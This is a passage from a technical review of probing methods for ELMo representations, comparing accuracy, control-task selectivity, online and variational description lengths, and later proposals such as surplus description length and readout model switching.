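| 1 | Control | 91.9% | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | Tags | 97.3% | 103 | 115 |
| 2 | Control | 89.4% | 612 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control labels than on the tags, yet the control labels take more bits to send. The probe has to learn each word's arbitrary control label separately, but the tags of similar words follow a pattern that it can learn from fewer examples or store in fewer weights.

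Voita and Titov conclude that description length gives the correct answer here and accuracy the wrong one. This is reasonable if the question is whether the vectors are organised around tags. But the control code would be long for any representation, because nothing can compress random labels. For example, if the text had 40,000 word types and each random label carried 4 bits, any code would need at least 160,000 bits on average to send them. The informative result is therefore that the tags need far fewer bits.

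On layer 0, the control code is 1.6 times as long as the tag code with the variational method and 1.7 times as long with the online method, which is less than the "at least twice larger" that Voita and Titov write. On the contextual layers, it is five to six times as long, or slightly more.

The tag codes and selectivity also rank the contextual layers differently. Layer 2 is more selective than layer 1, but sending the tags with layer 2 takes about 20% more bits. These results are compatible because only selectivity depends on performance on arbitrary labels. But the tag code doesn't show whether layer 1 needs fewer bits only because words are easier to recognise there.

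The variational method also shows how large a probe each task needs. Every probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. The table gives the probes' sizes after training removed the unnecessary neurons, along with the approximate number of weights these sizes imply.

| Layer | Labels | Inputs kept | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tags | 406 | 33 | 49 | 17,000 |
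| 0 | Control | 427 | 214 | 137 | 127,000 |
| 1 | Tags | 664 | 55 | 35 | 40,000 |
| 1 | Control | 824 | 272 | 260 | 307,000 |
| 2 | Tags | 750 | 75 | 41 | 61,000 |
| 2 | Control | 815 | 308 | 481 | 421,000 |

On each layer, the control probe keeps about seven times as many weights as the tagging probe. Hewitt and Liang had to choose a probe's size by hand to separate the two tasks, whereas here training determines the size. But a small probe doesn't guarantee a short code. Layer 0 has the smallest tagging probe and the longest tag code, because the probe can't resolve ambiguous words and the sender has to use bits to correct its errors.

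### Stability

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probe settings, using one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units each. On layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control labels than on the tags in eight of the ten settings. The control code was longer than the tag code in all ten.

The tag codes hardly changed across settings. The online code took 87 to 96 kbits for layer 1 and 107 to 116 kbits for layer 2, so layer 1 had the shorter code in every setting. It also had the shorter code across five random seeds, although the ranking of the two layers by accuracy changed. Codelength has the advantage of using the probabilities that a probe assigns, not only its top choice, and of including the probe's performance throughout training.

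The control codes were much less stable. On layer 2, the online control code ranged from 696 to 1,016 kbits, with the smallest probes giving the longest codes. A small probe can't memorise all the arbitrary labels, so correcting its mistakes takes more bits. The difference between tag and control codes had the same direction in every setting, but its size depended on the probe. All ten settings used MLPs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a linear probe would give the same results.

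### Trained and random ELMo

The control-task experiment used only the trained ELMo. To find out what training contributed, Voita and Titov also measured codelengths for their version of ELMo with random orthonormal matrices above layer 0. For this comparison they used a different corpus, with 2.07 million training labels and 48 tags, and a probe with smaller hidden layers. The codelengths are again in kbits.

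| Layer | Network | Accuracy | Online code | Variational code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trained | 91.3% | 462 | 483 |
| 1 | Trained | 97.8% | 192 | 209 |
| 1 | Random | 95.7% | 294 | 273 |
| 2 | Trained | 97.5% | 216 | 252 |
| 2 | Random | 95.7% | 294 | 273 |

The random network's code is longer than the trained network's with both methods, but the gap is larger with the online method. On layer 1, the random network's code is 53% longer with the online method and 31% with the variational one. On layer 2, it is 36% longer with the online method but only 8% with the variational one.

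One likely reason is that the two methods train their probes differently. The accuracies in the table come from the standard probe, which the online code also uses. The variational probe trained for at least 200 passes over the data, without dropout. It reached 96.8% on both random layers and 97.3% on layer 2 of the trained network, slightly below the standard probe's accuracy on that layer. The trained network's lead on layer 2 shrank from 1.8 points with the standard probe to about 0.6 with the variational probe, close to the near-tie that Hewitt and Liang found with Proj0.

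These results are more direct evidence about part of speech than the selectivity gap, because they involve no arbitrary labels. They show that tags are easier to learn from the trained layers than from these random ones. They also show how much the random layers provide. Layer 0 needs 462 kbits with the online code, the random layer 2 needs 294 and the trained layer 2 needs 216. The random layer therefore achieves

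$$\frac{462 - 294}{462 - 216} \approx 68\%$$

of the trained layer's saving over layer 0. With the variational code, its share is 91%. Access to neighbouring words accounts for most of the saving, even when random weights supply it.

Voita and Titov go further, writing that for all tasks the random network's compression is closer to layer 0's than to the trained network's, and that its gain from context is at most half as large as the trained network's. They define compression as the length of a code without a probe divided by the actual codelength. With the variational code for tagging, compression is 23.4 for layer 0, 41.4 for both random layers, and 54.0 and 44.7 for trained layers 1 and 2. For tagging, then, the random network's compression is closer to the trained network's at both layers, contrary to their claim.

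Voita and Titov expect the random network's codes to be longer than the trained network's, but their results include an exception in coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases, such as "the followers" and "they", refer to the same thing. On layer 2, the variational code takes 54.3 kbits with the random network and 56.8 with the trained one, while the online code takes 65 and 55, so which network looks better depends on the code used. Voita and Titov also write that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 for all tasks, but with the online code, layer 2 is slightly better for named entities (26 kbits against 27) and for relations between nouns (8.6 against 8.8).

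The contrast is much clearer elsewhere. The online code for labeling phrase types from layer 1 is 570 kbits long with the trained network and 1,081 kbits with the random one.

None of these figures is for Proj0, which has one untrained bidirectional LSTM instead of two layers of random orthonormal matrices. The differences between Zhang and Bowman's random layers showed that such choices can matter, so Proj0's codelength could be higher or lower than 294 kbits.

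### Rankings can depend on the amount of data

An online codelength sums a probe's losses from the first example to the last, so it depends on the number of examples. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) object in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that a larger dataset can therefore reverse a ranking of representations.

They plot the expected loss $L(n)$ of a probe against the number of labelled examples $n$ it trained on. The usual evaluation reads the height of this curve at one value of $n$. Description length is roughly the area under the curve up to $n$:

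$$L^{\text{online}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(i).$$

One of their examples shows how rankings can reverse. Each input is a string of $d$ random bits, and its label depends on whether a fixed but unknown subset of those bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The two representations are a noisy copy of the label and the raw string.

Suppose $d = 100$ and the noisy copy is wrong 10% of the time. Sending each label then takes about 0.47 bits with the noisy copy, regardless of the number of examples. With the raw string, each label gives one equation about the unknown subset, so a learner that can solve these equations uses one bit for each of 100 independent examples and none afterwards. Sending 100 labels therefore takes about 47 bits with the noisy copy and up to 100 with the raw string. For 1,000 labels, the totals are 469 bits and 100 bits.

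Whitney and colleagues found a reversal in ELMo too. They used Voita and Titov's tagging code and the same MLP-2 probe. The losses and codelengths are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Labels | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 | Online code | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | Loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 474,838 | Online code | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

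Layer 0 has the shortest code with 461 labels but by far the longest with 474,838. A probe can learn a word's most common tag from few examples, but it needs more to learn how context changes the tag.

Whitney and colleagues say that the best choice by validation loss also changes with dataset size, which is true in their experiment on handwritten digits but not in the ELMo results. On ELMo, layer 1 has the lowest loss at both sizes, though only barely at 461, and a shorter code than layer 2 at both. The reversal therefore affects the comparison with layer 0 but not the order of the contextual layers.

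They didn't test a random network. Zhang and Bowman's untrained network fell further behind when labels were scarce, so a smaller dataset would probably increase the trained network's relative advantage rather than reverse it. But the size of that advantage is hard to interpret without knowing how much data the probe had. In the example with four kinds of labels, the random layer's code is 86% longer than the trained layer's after 500 labels and 70% longer after 1,000. If the final rates of 0.2 bits per label for the trained layer and 0.25 for the random layer continued, the random layer's code would be only 33% longer after 10,000.

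### Setting a target loss

Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss $\varepsilon$ and measuring what it takes to reach it. Surplus description length counts only the loss above the target:

$$\text{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\, L(i) - \varepsilon\big).$$

A simpler alternative, $\varepsilon$ sample complexity, is the number of labelled examples a probe needs to reach the target:

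$$\varepsilon\text{SC} = \min\{\, n : L(n) \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

With a target of 0.3 bits in the four-label example, the trained layer has a surplus of $100 \times 1.7 = 170$ bits and reaches the target after 100 labels. The random layer has a surplus of $170 + 400 \times 0.5 = 370$ bits and reaches it after 500. More labels wouldn't change any of these numbers. If a dataset is too small for the probe to reach the target, the method gives a lower bound instead of a ranking.

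With 461 labels, none of the ELMo layers reached the target of 0.1 nats. With the larger dataset, layer 1 reached it after 237,967 labels and layer 2 after 474,838, while layer 0 never did. The surplus was 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2.

These measures depend on the target loss instead of the dataset size. Layer 2's surplus is 2.6 times layer 1's, although its ordinary code is only 24% longer. Layer 2's loss fell only to 0.09, so it would have missed a slightly stricter target of 0.085 with the available data. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw input and using its validation loss as the target. They acknowledge that their measures also depend on the probe and training procedure.

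### Replies and further proposals

Pimentel and Cotterell reply that surplus description length can itself grow without limit. They consider the version in which the target is the true uncertainty about the labels, which Whitney and colleagues had described as bounded. In that case, the surplus is the amount of information that the dataset provides about the probe's weights. More data keeps determining the weights more precisely, so this amount never stops growing. In a standard statistical model with $k$ weights, the excess loss after $n$ examples is about $k/(2n)$ nats, and adding this up over the examples gives roughly

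$$\frac{k}{2} \ln n.$$

The objection doesn't apply if the target is above the true uncertainty and the probe can reach it, because the surplus stops growing once the loss stays below the target. Pimentel and Cotterell prefer their own measure, which measures the reduction in loss per example, because it converges as the data grow, although it still varies with dataset size.

Immer and colleagues address the dependence on the probe by using the Bayesian evidence to choose the best probe for each representation, from linear probes and MLPs with different amounts of regularisation. Across 28 tasks, random representations never beat pretrained ones.

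This doesn't settle the comparison with Proj0, because Immer and colleagues didn't test random networks. One of their baselines gives every token a new random vector, which contains no information, and another gives every word type a fixed random vector. They say overfitting explains earlier findings, including Hewitt and Liang's, that random representations match or beat trained ones, but it can't explain Proj0's 97.1% accuracy on held-out text.

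*Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (Li, Bornschein and Hutter, 2023) also uses description length but lets the code switch between probes. A simple probe can encode the early labels, and a more flexible one can encode later labels once there is enough data to train it. A representation's codelength therefore depends less on the choice of a single probe.
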